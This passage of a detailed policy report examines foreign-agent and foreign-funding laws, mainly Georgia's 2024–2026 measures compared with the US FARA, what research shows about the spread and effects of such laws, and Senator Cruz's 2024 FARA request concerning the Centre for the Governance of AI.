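| Foreign link | Order, request, direction or control | More than 20 percent of income | FARA's wording, possibly extended to financing |
| Activity | Political work, public relations, handling money or representation before officials | None beyond being a nonprofit or news outlet | Same as FARA |
| Exemptions | Commercial, academic, registered lobbying and "other activities" | Sports federations, blood institutions | Similar list, with little room for nonprofits |
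| Registration by officials without consent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heaviest penalty | Five years in prison | Fine of 25,000 lari | Five years in prison |

The comparison with FARA is much stronger for the 2025 act, but the details differ. In FARA, the phrase about activities "financed" by a foreign principal describes an intermediary who passes on a request. The Expert Council on NGO Law, working from an unofficial translation, read the Georgian version as covering a group that the foreign principal itself finances. If Georgian courts agree, foreign funding could take the place of a foreign request, and a group that relies mainly on Dutch grants could be an agent even if no one in the Netherlands asked it to do anything.

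The Georgian law's exemptions are also narrower than FARA's. The Expert Council thought they would help only nonprofits doing nonpolitical work such as fundraising, while FARA's exemption for "other activities" has long covered some political work. According to Human Rights Watch, the Georgian enforcement body can register people as agents on its own initiative and demand information from groups it has not designated. The U.S. Justice Department has to go to court if someone refuses to register.

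The other large difference is in the courts. Georgia copied the word "request" but not the American ruling that narrowed it. When the Venice Commission reviewed the 2025 act that October, it rejected the "exact analogue" argument for this reason. Civil.ge's *Venice Commission Slams Georgia's Foreign Funding Laws, Calls for Repeal, Revision* quotes the Commission's view that case law, legal principles and the institutions that apply a statute matter as well as its text.

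However, if another government can copy a law almost word for word and use it against its critics, the law is dangerously broad. In 2024 the Venice Commission distinguished FARA as requiring "a very high degree of control" over the agent, but that describes how American officials usually apply the act better than it describes the act's wording. Robinson warned in 2020 that officials could use FARA's breadth to stifle dissent, and the Expert Council cites that warning in its opinion on Georgia.

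Georgian Dream is therefore mostly right that it copied the American text, but the copy gives nonprofits much weaker protection. In the US, nonprofits' protection comes partly from court rulings, which officials cannot easily undo, and partly from the Justice Department's restraint. The department's recent opinions on nonprofits show that it can take a harder line without a change to the statute.

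### Registration and enforcement

By January 2026, 385 of Georgia's 3,987 active noncommercial organizations had registered under the 2024 law. Many of the other 3,602 get little or no money from abroad and have no duty to register, so they can't all be counted as refusing. Refusal is clearer among the 136 organizations that jointly challenged the law at the ECtHR. Only three of them had registered, the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association (GYLA) told Human Rights Watch. The groups that refused took a chance that the ministry would not punish them, and by February 20, 2026, it had not fined any of them.

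The 2025 act produced even fewer registrations, with only 12 agents on its register in December 2025. In the summer of 2025, the Anti-Corruption Bureau wrote to at least seven organizations asking why they had not registered and warning of criminal liability. Five replied with legal arguments and never received an answer. Human Rights Watch's account, published in July 2026, mentions no prosecution under the act.

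The authorities also made much greater use of their powers to demand information. In June 2025 courts ordered eight prominent groups to hand over extensive records to the bureau. From September the bureau sent demands under the grants law to about 100 organizations, asking for 18 months of information, including personal data about the people they had helped. Dozens challenged the demands in court and lost. Grlz Wave, a queer feminist media platform, paid a lawyer $2,000 to answer one demand. It also turned down new funding and returned some it had already received.

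The most damaging measure, freezing groups' accounts, did not depend on any of the new laws. Protests broke out in late 2024 after the government put off talks on joining the European Union, and in early 2025 prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into alleged "sabotage" by protesters and their supporters. Under that investigation, the authorities froze the accounts of five groups in March and seven more in August. Some of the first five had paid protesters' fines. One of the seven said a judge had cited its purchase of 30 gas masks and protective goggles, and several flags, to justify the freeze. The group said the equipment was for staff who monitored or peacefully attended the protests.

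No organization or representative had been charged in the investigation by July 2026. One group had enough money to operate until the end of that year but could not use it, and a representative called the freeze "the most severe" of all the measures since 2024. The freeze prevented groups from paying staff from their accounts, whereas a group that refused to register might never be fined.

Investigators have also questioned people for talking to foreigners. In April 2026 the State Security Service summoned Ucha Nanuashvili, a former public defender of Georgia, over information given to an expert for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Officials then made him sign an agreement not to discuss the questioning.

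### What happened to the money

The government has rejected few grant applications under the consent rule, but much of the money requested was still awaiting approval in its latest figures. It told Human Rights Watch that it had received 222 applications between April 2025 and June 2026, approved 177, rejected 10 and was still reviewing 35. Those 35 grants, which groups can't use until they are approved, were worth over 44 million lari, about 40 percent of all the money requested, and were on average nearly four times as large as the approved ones.

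The approval rate also leaves out grants that donors never tried to make. The OSCE expert reported that many donors stopped supporting Georgian groups directly after the consent rule appeared. The prime minister told the expert that the government approves grants without "political content", so applicants have a reason to omit it. Human Rights Watch identified rejected grants that included a British embassy project for four groups to monitor the 2025 local elections and an LGBT rights organization's project to provide healthcare to marginalized people. The authorities gave the LGBT organization no reason for refusing.

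Of the 136 organizations in the ECtHR case, 109 said they had trouble raising money or could not raise any, and 97 had lost some or all of their staff. Of 114 community organizations active in 2024, 37 were still operating in 2025. GYLA suspended its free legal aid after the 2026 amendments, and smaller groups that had depended on its lawyers lost that help when they needed it to deal with the new rules. Knowledge Café, which runs a community space, turned down a foreign donor's equipment for programming and robotics workshops because it did not want to attract attention.

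These numbers do not isolate the effect of the laws, because the United States canceled most of its foreign aid programs in early 2025, which would have hurt Georgian organizations even without them. Still, groups that refused or returned money did so because of the laws, and groups with frozen accounts lost access to money that donors had already given.

### The ruling party's defense

In 2024 Georgian officials told the Venice Commission that some associations were harming democracy by spreading disinformation under foreign influence. They also said the register was purely informative. The law states that it does not restrict what registered organizations may do.

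The law did not focus on Russian money or on covert work, although fear of covert foreign influence is reasonable in a country where Russian troops occupy about a fifth of the territory. Georgia already required broadcasters to publish their sources of finance, and a public tax register listed many donor-funded projects and the groups that carried them out. The commission asked why these disclosure rules were not enough and got no convincing answer. It also expected the new label to scare off Georgian donors, who would not want their names in the filings of a group that supposedly served a foreign power.

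Georgian Dream later defended its laws more as a way to stop foreign funding than as a source of information about it. Amnesty International USA quotes the party's January 2026 announcement that the new package would make it "significantly more difficult" to finance "unrest, violence or revolutionary processes" from abroad. The March amendments go beyond foreign funding of violence, which a state may forbid. They apply to peaceful attempts to influence policy, and they require consent even when no one suspects a crime.

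In September 2026 Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze went further and called NGOs "an artificial phenomenon" invented for foreign political intervention. The Messenger's *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says* (2026) reports his argument that NGOs did not exist a century ago. GYLA's chair, Tamar Oniani, replied that Georgians had organized a society for spreading literacy in the nineteenth century, under the writer Ilia Chavchavadze.

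Kobakhidze made the remark while explaining why the state would close its own grants agency by the end of the year. The government had created the agency in April 2025 to offer nonprofits an alternative to foreign money. Closing it weakens the claim that Georgian Dream objects only to where the money comes from.

### Responses from abroad

Georgia became a candidate for EU membership in December 2023, and EU officials warned in April 2024 that the foreign-influence law could damage its chances. Parliament adopted the law anyway, and in June EU leaders said the accession process had in effect stopped. The EU has not imposed joint sanctions on the officials responsible because its members have not agreed unanimously, as such sanctions require. The CJEU's ruling against Hungary's register does not bind Georgia, which is not a member, though the Venice Commission considered the ruling's reasoning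 directly applicable.

The United States responded in 2024 by restricting visas and pausing more than $95 million in aid. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 349 to 42 to pass the MEGOBARI Act, a bill to support Georgian democracy and counter Russian influence, but it has not become law. By then Georgian Dream had justified its copy of FARA with an explanatory note citing the new Trump administration's statements about the misuse of foreign aid.

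In October 2025 the Venice Commission recommended that Georgia repeal its copy of FARA and its new ban on foreign funding for broadcasters, and repeal or thoroughly revise the consent rule. It accepted the restrictions on foreign in-kind help for political parties, because parties compete for power and states have more freedom to regulate them. Levan Makhashvili, who chairs a parliamentary committee for Georgian Dream, said the party had "not sought the commission's opinion", according to JAMnews' *We definitely won't repeal the laws*.

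Unlike Russia, Georgia still belongs to the Council of Europe and has a legal duty to carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The court has largely finished considering the joint complaint by the 136 organizations and four individuals against the 2024 law, according to InterPressNews' *The European Court of Human Rights has opened the substantive examination*. A second case, filed in September 2025, challenges the copy of FARA. The judges have asked Georgia whether it restricted rights for a hidden purpose. Doing so would be a separate violation of the European Convention on Human Rights and would contradict the claim that the law serves transparency.

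The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, intervened in the second case with written comments in September 2026. The Messenger's *Council of Europe Rights Commissioner Challenges Georgia's Foreign Agents Law* (2026) quotes his view that the act creates administrative control "comparable in intrusiveness" to that under Russia's laws. The comparison fits the act's powers better than their use so far, since Georgia's register was tiny compared with Russia's at the end of 2025.

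Neither case appeared to have been decided by early December 2026. On December 4, Human Rights Watch announced that it had made a submission to the court about financial measures against Georgian groups, including frozen bank accounts. A ruling on the accounts may be more urgent for these groups than one on the registers, because it could return money they need to stay open.

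## How far such laws have spread and what their effects have been

Many countries besides Russia, Hungary and Georgia have restricted foreign money for nonprofits. Counts range from 39 to more than 130, mainly because researchers count different things. *Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) found laws limiting foreign aid to local groups in 39 of the world's 153 low- and middle-income countries. *Pushing Back or Backing Down?* (Right, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) also counted laws that obstruct registration or ban political work, and found that 60 aid-receiving countries passed at least one seriously restrictive law between 2005 and 2019. *The Assault on Civil Society* (Chaudhry, 2022) found that more than 130 states had repressed nonprofits by law or violence since the end of the Cold War.

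Foreign-agent laws make up only part of these totals. ICNL (2025) defines "foreign influence registration laws" as rules that require people to register after they receive foreign money or act for a foreign party. That definition includes FARA but would exclude a law that only requires advance permission, even though permission is the stricter requirement. EU SEE's *Foreign agents laws*, based on a monitoring system that covers 86 countries, reports that "dozens" of countries have some kind of foreign-agent law.

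Kyrgyzstan adopted such a law in 2024 and El Salvador in 2025, according to CIVICUS. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *New analysis warns of growing use of foreign agents laws* reports the same trend in Paraguay, Peru and Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia and Herzegovina.

Autocracies use these restrictions more than democracies do. In Chaudhry's data for 1990 to 2013, autocracies restricted foreign funding in about 14 percent of years and democracies in under 2 percent. The gap was smaller for bans on political activity by nonprofits, which autocracies had in 29 percent of years and democracies in 18 percent.

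India is a prominent democratic exception. Efrat and Yair note that its 2010 law bars organizations of a "political nature" from receiving foreign money. A 2025 change bars foreign-funded groups from distributing news content. Devex's *Foreign agent laws are spreading like wildfire and crippling NGOs* describes groups trying to work out whether the ban covers newsletters and policy briefs.

Counting new laws also leaves out the pressure governments can apply under existing ones. In April 2025 Slovakia's parliament imposed new reporting duties on nonprofits, after dropping plans for a special category of groups with foreign support. The Constitutional Court struck the law down that December, and the provisions lapsed in February 2026. Two weeks later the government ordered a large audit of nonprofits under powers it already had, according to *When civil society repression looks like ordinary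 administration* (Kalin, 2026). The audit covers public funding, procurement, labor law and data protection, so a group can still spend months answering inspectors even though the 2025 reporting duties no longer apply.

### When governments adopt restrictions

Dupuy, Ron and Prakash found that governments are more likely to restrict foreign funding when aid is growing. The risk is particularly high after a competitive election, according to earlier research that Chaudhry reviews. Opponents may then dispute the result, and the government may see foreign-funded groups as the opposition's allies.

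The risk of a legal crackdown was 12 to 15 percent lower in countries with about 2,000 registered international nonprofits, three times the average of 667, according to OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?* International groups can lobby against a bill, which may explain some of the difference. But a government that has let so many register was probably less hostile to begin with.

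Fear of losing aid can deter a government from passing such a law. *Defunding Dissent* (2013), which used data from nearly 100 countries, found that governments restrict foreign support when they feel vulnerable at home, but that fear of retaliation from abroad can restrain them. Kyrgyzstan's parliament rejected a Russian-style bill in 2016, and legislators who voted against it said the country needed the money for healthcare, education and farming, but Kyrgyzstan passed its law eight years later. Kenyan legislators also rejected a proposal to cap foreign funding at 15 percent, after a campaign warned that it would harm some 8,500 organizations.

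Chaudhry asked why a government would use law against nonprofits when it could use force. The theory is that violence suits an immediate threat but invites condemnation, while a law can weaken groups before they cause trouble. To test this, Chaudhry compared legal restrictions and attacks on activists across all but the smallest countries. Legal restrictions were more common where elections were more competitive, and violence was more common where there were more protests.

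The pattern fits the theory but does not prove that governments that passed these laws would otherwise have used force. The measures are also rough. The violence figures cover only allegations that Amnesty International recorded, so they miss abuses it never heard about. The election scale reaches its maximum once the largest party gets less than 75 percent of the vote, so a lopsided contest can score the same as a very close one.

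### Aid after a restrictive law

Right and colleagues tracked aid from 19 donor governments to 110 countries between 2005 and 2019. For each donor-recipient pair, they compared aid before and after a restrictive law, using pairs without such a law to estimate what would otherwise have happened. Donors that give a large share of their aid to democracy work, such as Sweden and Denmark, cut their democracy aid by 70 percent after a law passed. The cuts averaged $3.3 million a year per pair and lasted through the end of the study period. Other donors did not change their aid.

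Some donors had promised to support civil society under restrictive laws, and Sweden's aid agency made this one of its two highest priorities for 2016 to 2022. But donors that work through local advocacy groups may have nobody left to fund once a law has closed or frightened those groups. In Uzbekistan, funding rules obstructed 80 percent of foreign grants to local organizations.

Studies disagree about whether other aid falls too. The review *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* (2025) brings together the results of *Defunding Dissent*, *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?* (Dupuy and Prakash, 2018), and *Are Donors Really Responding?* (Chaudhry and Heiss, 2025). In the table, bilateral aid means aid from one government directly to another country.

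| Study | Aid measured | Change after a restrictive law |
|---|---|---|
| *Defunding Dissent* | All bilateral aid | Down $25 million on average |
| Dupuy and Prakash | All bilateral aid, 1993–2012 | Down 32 percent |
| Chaudhry and Heiss | All official aid, 1981–2012 | Down 30 to 40 percent after limits on advocacy, no significant fall after barriers to registration |
| Right and colleagues | Democracy aid from the donors most committed to it, 2005–2019 | Down 70 percent |

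The disagreement matters because it affects how much a government stands to lose by passing a restrictive law. A one-third cut in all aid would take money for roads and clinics from ministries, while a cut only in democracy aid would remove funding for the government's critics and leave the rest in place. Right and colleagues favor the second account and conclude that donors have given governments a strong incentive to pass such laws. But some of their estimates also show smaller cuts in economic aid, so the question remains open.

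All four studies find that some official aid falls after a restrictive law, and Chaudhry and Heiss add that donors move money from sensitive causes to ones the government can accept. The main weakness of this research is that statistical controls can't fully separate a donor's response to the law from its response to the arrests, disputed elections or general turn toward autocracy that often accompany it. The figures also exclude grants from private foundations.

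Experiments on private donors have produced conflicting results. In an earlier study that the review describes, Americans were willing to give substantially more to nonprofits under legal restriction, particularly privately funded human rights groups. When Chaudhry and colleagues later had likely donors choose among nonprofits, a crackdown lowered a group's chance of selection by about 10 percentage points. Financial transparency offset that loss. Under a crackdown, donors chose transparent groups about 25 percent of the time and others about 16 percent. The rate was also about 25 percent for groups that had good relations with their government but were not transparent. Both experiments measured stated intentions rather than actual donations.

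### Which groups survived in Ethiopia

The clearest figures on how such laws affect the groups themselves come from Ethiopia. A 2009 law there required organizations working on rights to raise 90 percent of their money inside the country, where very little was available. It also capped administrative costs at 30 percent of a group's budget, and officials could count free legal aid as an administrative cost.

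Within two years the number of registered local nonprofits fell by a quarter, from 2,275 to 1,701. The number of international organizations, which were better able to adapt, fell only from 266 to 262. Human rights groups suffered most. Of the 125 that existed when the law passed, only about 10 percent registered under the new rules.

These figures record actual registrations, so they are stronger evidence than a survey of worried directors, but they don't show how much work stopped. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015), in *Who survived?*, point out that foreign money had also encouraged sham "briefcase" organizations, and losing those would have done the public little harm. But a group that dropped its human rights work to stay registered would count as a survivor. Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019.

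The damage these laws do to a group depends heavily on whether it can raise money at home. OBCT's *The real problem with 'foreign agent' laws isn't foreign funding* (2026) argues that the lack of domestic funding is the deeper threat to civil society. The Ethiopian groups would have found the 90 percent rule much easier to meet if they'd had local donors.

### Whether the label lowers trust

Kalin found that limiting new nonprofit rules to foreign-funded groups did not make them significantly more acceptable to people in Türkiye, Hungary or Slovakia, although governments that single out such groups presumably expect public approval. Whether the government cited transparency or national security made no significant difference either. In the experiment, run in the first half of 2026, about 5,200 people read a short news story about the rules, which included funding disclosure, limits on public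 activities and penalties. Kalin randomly varied which groups the rules covered and which reason the government gave.

In Türkiye, people thought that rules for foreign-funded groups were less likely to affect ordinary citizens' freedoms. A government might therefore benefit from public indifference to such rules even if it wins no approval for them.

The 2,613 Israelis in Efrat and Yair's experiment were likewise no more willing to restrict groups that were foreign-funded. Foreign funding raised their negative views of nonprofits only from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the money came from European governments, the US government or private foreign donors. A group's politics mattered much more. Right-wing respondents rated conservative groups at 0.47 and liberal ones at 0.65 on the same scale. Calling a group left-wing would therefore win an Israeli politician more support for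 restricting it than calling it foreign-funded.

A short survey text cannot reproduce the effect of years of hostile television coverage, and many respondents had heard such messages before the experiment. Dislike of foreign funding is common in some countries. In a poll by Hungary's Századvég Foundation, 62 percent had a negative view of political organizations and activists funded from abroad, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Hungarians Oppose Foreign Influence in Politics and Media, Survey Finds*. Kalin's results suggest that this dislike does not readily turn into support for new restrictions.

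Russian polls conflict on whether the "foreign agent" label has lost its effect through constant use. In the Levada Center's *Mass perception of “foreign agents”* (2023), 36 percent of Russians said they would think worse of a person or organization on the register, up from 26 percent two years earlier. Almost half said their opinion would not change. By respondents' own account, then, the label became more damaging as the state used it more.

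The war in Ukraine probably explains much of that increase. The Levada Center found that, among Russians who had heard of the law, the share who thought it protected the country from Western influence fell from 56 percent in 2016 to 43 percent in 2021. By late 2023, with Russia in open conflict with the West, half of all respondents held that view.

In a 2025 poll by the Russian state pollster VCIOM, only 30 percent of respondents said the term "foreign agent" stirred negative emotions, according to the state news agency TASS. In the 2016 survey cited in *Ecodefence*, 60 percent had reported negative associations. The questions differed, so the comparison does not establish a decline. Still, the term may frighten people less than it did when it suggested spies, since the best-known foreign agent in the 2025 poll was the comedian Maxim Galkin.

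People may also fail to notice a label. In 2021, 65 percent of Russians did not know that the state kept a register of "foreign agent" media, according to Meduza's *Polling shows that Russians just don’t care about ‘foreign agent’ designations* (2021). In an American experiment reported in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (2025), tags like those Twitter put on state-run outlets did not make people less likely to believe false claims, apparently because few people noticed them. Earlier studies, mostly about Russian outlets, had suggested that such tags work.

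Website traffic to Russia's independent media, most of which now work from exile, has fallen to between a third and a quarter of its level before 2022, according to CEPA, a think tank. Their traffic on Telegram and YouTube has grown four to six times. Because the state has also blocked sites and platforms, these figures can't isolate the effect of the foreign-agent label, but they show that large audiences still follow outlets the state has tried to discredit.

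Opinion polls may also miss the main way a label does harm. Zavyalova (2025), in *Stigmatization by an Authoritarian Government*, used interviews and archives to trace how Russian officials spread the stigma by burdening, isolating and intimidating the groups they had labeled. For example, a school might cancel a labeled group's lecture to avoid trouble with the ministry, even if the school has no opinion of the group.

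Groups also restrict themselves. In an experiment with nonprofit leaders in Cambodia, Uganda and Serbia, hostile official rhetoric made them less willing to work in a community. In a 2011 survey of 1,473 people from nonprofits that had taken foreign money, 37 percent said the greatest risk of accepting democracy aid was being called an "agent" or "stooge". These answers show what respondents feared, not whether they lost supporters. Nonprofit.hu's *Analysis of the impact of the draft law on transparency* reports that most Hungarian groups surveyed about the 2025 bill said their supporters, staff and partners had stayed loyal, and a few had gained support.

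### Fear of exposure and actual giving

Most of the evidence on exposure comes from the United States, and it again covers both what people fear and what they do. Candidates' refusal in 2012 to tell donors that their names would go online shows that the candidates feared a chilling effect. However, the study of 175,000 contributions to state campaigns found evidence against such an effect on donors.

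The contribution study deserves more weight for ordinary campaigns, but it could easily miss an effect on unpopular causes. If a thousand people give to a popular governor and ten give to a despised local group, all ten could stop giving without visibly changing the total.

Loss of funding is the best documented of the three harms. Aid records from different periods and the Ethiopian register both show it, although researchers still dispute how much of the aid loss the laws caused. Labeling has a small measured effect on public opinion, and the stronger evidence of damage comes from individual organizations whose partners withdrew. There is good evidence that exposure has led to severe reprisals in particular cases, but little that it reduces giving in general. A group planning for a restrictive law should therefore worry first about how long it could operate without its foreign grants.

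## The 2024 request to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI

Foreign-agent laws have mostly affected organizations that work on rights, elections or the environment. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to apply FARA to one that works on AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He said in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland that GovAI was influencing American policy without registering as the law required.

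GovAI is a nonprofit that studies how governments and companies should manage the risks of advanced AI and trains people to work in the field. It was part of the University of Oxford until 2021. At the end of 2024 it had 30 full-time staff and its British office was still in Oxford, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024) reports that the letter is dated November 21 and that Cruz released it on December 2. His press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), described it as a request for an investigation. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, he asked only for documents to assist his own investigation. He wanted records showing when GovAI had registered, if ever, and its correspondence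 with the Justice Department about registration since January 2023. He also wanted the department's communications with GovAI or other "foreign counterparts" under Justice AI, the department's AI initiative. He set a deadline of December 12.

### The San Francisco conference

Cruz wrote his request on the first day of a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area that GovAI organized with the UK AI Safety Institute, a British government body now called the AI Security Institute. Earlier that year, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how much risk from a model they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below that level. The conference was meant to help companies write these frameworks. It started just as a US-hosted meeting of national AI safety institutes was ending in San Francisco.

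Cruz said the guests would discuss "a new global regulatory framework". The call for papers, in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), was mostly about the companies' own frameworks, including how to test models and protect them from theft. It also covered who should set the limits on risk and what companies should tell only governments, which are topics close to regulation. American officials were also on the guest list. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, lists the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US cybersecurity agency among the organizations.

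### British leadership and an American "shell"

Cruz began his legal argument by trying to show that GovAI was foreign. He called its American branch "merely a shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. He added that its director, Ben Garfinkel, lived in Britain and that most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens.

In its annual report, published after the letter, GovAI describes the reverse relationship, in which the American entity, a 501(c)(3), wholly controls the British company. GovAI created this structure in 2024, when it left Effective Ventures, which had been its legal home. Three of the American entity's five board members worked for American institutions. Cruz had taken his list of directors from Britain's company register, which covers the British company.

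Cruz was probably right that at least part of GovAI was a foreign principal under FARA. The British company clearly was one, and the American parent may have been one too if its principal place of business was in Britain, where GovAI's director and main office were. The directors' citizenship makes no difference to whether either company was a foreign principal.

FARA requires agents to register, not principals. Cruz wrote that GovAI qualified as a "principal of a foreign agent" and concluded that it should register, without identifying anyone GovAI acted for. By that reasoning, a Canadian timber company that sent an American agency a comment on its own behalf would have to register as a foreign agent.

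Cruz's summary of the act also changed its meaning. He wrote that organizations must register if they engage in political activities for a foreign principal that finances them "in whole or in major part". In the act, those words apply to an intermediary rather than to the agent. Cruz's version would make foreign funding a trigger for registration under FARA, as Georgia's copy may have done. Even that trigger might not have covered GovAI, whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). But GovAI also had anonymous donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its money came from abroad.

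### Comments, a Senate forum and meetings in Washington

Cruz had a stronger case that GovAI engaged in "political activities", which FARA defines very broadly. GovAI had sent comments on AI policy to several agencies, including the White House science office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and these almost certainly qualify. GovAI also listed among its policy advice a statement that the economist Anton Korinek had given the Senate's AI Insight Forum on how advanced AI might affect jobs.

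The letter also says that GovAI staff "personally lobbied policymakers". Cruz's source was GovAI's 2023 report, which says only that Garfinkel and a colleague, Markus Anderljung, "met with policymakers in Washington, DC". A researcher can answer an official's technical questions without trying to change policy. But GovAI's stated mission is to help institutions make better decisions about AI, so it would struggle to argue that its director went to Washington without that aim.

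Cruz also pointed out that draft NIST guidance cited GovAI several times and that GovAI belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. This suggests that American officials found its research useful, but not that anyone abroad had asked GovAI to influence them.

### The academic exemption

In a footnote, Cruz said that none of FARA's exemptions applied to GovAI, but he discussed just the one for people engaged "only" in academic or scientific work. He argued that GovAI did not qualify because it advocated for policies.

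Cruz cited a June 2023 Justice Department opinion about an American nonprofit that taught a foreign language. A foreign association with government funding was going to pay the nonprofit for cultural projects, under a contract that required it to link historical topics to current issues. The department considered this political and refused the exemption, according to ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*. GovAI's circumstances were very different, but Cruz described the department's general position correctly. Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022) explains that this position comes from the department's regulations.

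A court might not agree with those regulations. A legal commentary co-written by Ovtchinnikova notes that the ban on political activities does not appear in the statute. It argues that Congress more likely meant to protect scholarly work that is also political, since people who do nothing registrable need no exemption. This reasoning is a little overstated, because FARA also covers some nonpolitical work, such as fundraising, for which scholars could still use the exemption. But if a court accepted the argument, GovAI could say that its comments to agencies applied its published research, though it would be harder to describe private meetings with officials as scholarship.

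### Who could be the agent

GovAI would need an exemption only if someone there was a foreign agent. In *Senator Urges DOJ To Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley, Capeloto (2024) reads the letter as an argument that foreign interests direct and control GovAI's American branch. On that reading, the branch would be the agent, but there are two other possibilities.

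| Possible agent | Foreign principal | Facts that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's American entity | GovAI's British company | Which of the two makes the decisions in practice |
| Staff who met officials in Washington | Whichever part of GovAI counts as foreign | Who employed them, and what they asked officials to do |
| GovAI as a whole | UK AI Safety Institute | What GovAI agreed to do for the institute, and whether the institute requested any of its advocacy |

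Whether the American entity counts as an agent depends on control. In the June 2025 opinion, the Justice Department found that a nonprofit carrying on a foreign organization's mission was an agent because that organization appointed its entire board and the two shared a chief executive. At GovAI, by contrast, the American entity formally controls the British company. If the American board directs the company in practice, Capeloto's version of the argument fails. The argument would be much stronger if managers in Oxford made the decisions and the American board merely approved them.

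The strongest argument for registration under the statute, which Cruz did not make, concerns individual staff, since a foreign principal's employees can be its agents. In January 2022 the Justice Department told a vice president of a foreign university to register because the job involved managing relations with the US government, even though the university received no money from its own government. If Garfinkel and Anderljung worked for a foreign GovAI entity and urged officials to adopt a policy, the same reasoning could apply to them.

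In May 2024, however, the department decided that a foreign volunteer who planned to lobby Congress for an American nonprofit did not have to register. The two GovAI researchers would resemble that volunteer if they acted for the American entity and that entity's principal place of business was in the United States. The meetings took place while GovAI was still part of Effective Ventures, so investigators would also have to establish who employed the researchers at the time.

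Cruz did not discuss the exemption for "other activities", which may be GovAI's best defense against either of these claims. The exemption allowed the nonprofit in the June 2025 opinion to recommend policies for online platforms to American officials without registering, because the nonprofit worked on American problems. GovAI could make the same argument about a comment on how American agencies should oversee American AI companies, but it would have more trouble making it about its work on international agreements.

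The outcome would still be hard to predict. Covington's *DOJ Posts Then Takes Down Seventeen New Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the nonprofit the Justice Department exempted in June 2025 seemed to have stronger foreign ties than the one it had told to register in October 2024 for organizing a conference abroad.

### The work with the British institute

A finding that GovAI acted for the British government would be more serious, because GovAI could then lose the exemption for "other activities". Cruz mentioned GovAI's "research collaborations" with the UK AI Safety Institute, but GovAI has described closer ties. It says it wrote papers with the institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, and lent staff to the institute and its parent department.

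None of this shows that the institute directed what GovAI said in Washington. Advice and staff went from GovAI to the British government, which fits GovAI influencing the government at least as well as the reverse. Timing also counts against the idea in the case of Korinek's statement to the Senate forum, which is dated November 1, 2023, the same week that Britain launched the institute.

The Justice Department's opinions support both sides. In May 2023 it considered an American nonprofit that wanted to train first responders in a foreign country and lobby Congress to strengthen that country's security. The department found no agency relationship, because the nonprofit was acting on its "own initiative". That December it took a much stricter view of a nonprofit that worked on atrocity crimes and had discussed training a foreign government's officials and sharing information with them. The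 nonprofit also planned to send information to American officials and would decide for itself what to send. The department called this independence "irrelevant", reasoning that once a group is a foreign government's agent, the government does not have to direct each political act.

On the stricter view, GovAI could be in legal trouble if it had agreed to do tasks for the institute, even if the institute never mentioned American policy. The terms of their collaboration would therefore matter more than anything Cruz cited.

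The San Francisco conference is the clearest example of joint work in the United States. In the October 2024 opinion, the Justice Department treated an American conference co-host as the agent of its foreign partner. But FARA.us' *FARA Advisory Opinion Index* points out that their agreement expressly created a principal-agent relationship, and criticizes the department for not considering how collaboration differs from agency. Travel payments decided that case but played a much smaller part in the plans for San Francisco. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024) says guests would generally pay their own way, though the British government would consider helping a small number of researchers. If GovAI had paid guests' travel costs at the institute's request, it would have been closer to the nonprofit in that opinion.

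### The senator's concern about disclosure

Cruz's wider complaint, which does not depend on whether GovAI broke the law, was that European governments had burdened American technology companies abroad and were now helping to write the rules in the United States. In April 2024 the Biden administration had agreed with Britain to align their approaches to testing AI models, and in September it had signed an international treaty on AI. According to Cruz, the administration had not given Congress the text of the British agreement or sent the treaty to the Senate for approval. He wrote that Americans had "a right to know" which foreign actors were trying to regulate American companies.

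A senator is entitled to ask to see an agreement that may affect American rules. Cruz also had some reason for concern about the conference, since a foreign government was helping to bring AI companies and American officials together at a closed event. But registering GovAI would not have given Congress the agreement with Britain. The two governments made it directly, so Congress would have had to get it from the administration.

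GovAI's advocacy was largely public, and Cruz took much of his evidence from its annual report. Registration could still have added important information, because an agent must file its agreements with its foreign principal. If GovAI had been acting for the British institute, the public could have read the terms. Other parts of the letter had no bearing on FARA, such as the claim that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy".

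### What followed

GovAI said it knew of the request and would cooperate with the authorities if required. It called itself "a strictly independent organisation". The Justice Department did not immediately answer questions from a reporter, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*.

The department does not appear to have replied publicly or brought a charge, and GovAI does not appear to have registered. ICNL's tracker of congressional letters about FARA lists Cruz's request without a response. Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January 2025, which gave him more power to pursue the matter, but he does not appear to have taken further public action against GovAI. One plausible reason for the lack of follow-up is that much of his complaint was about the Biden administration, which left office eight weeks after he wrote. The department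 could also have made confidential inquiries.

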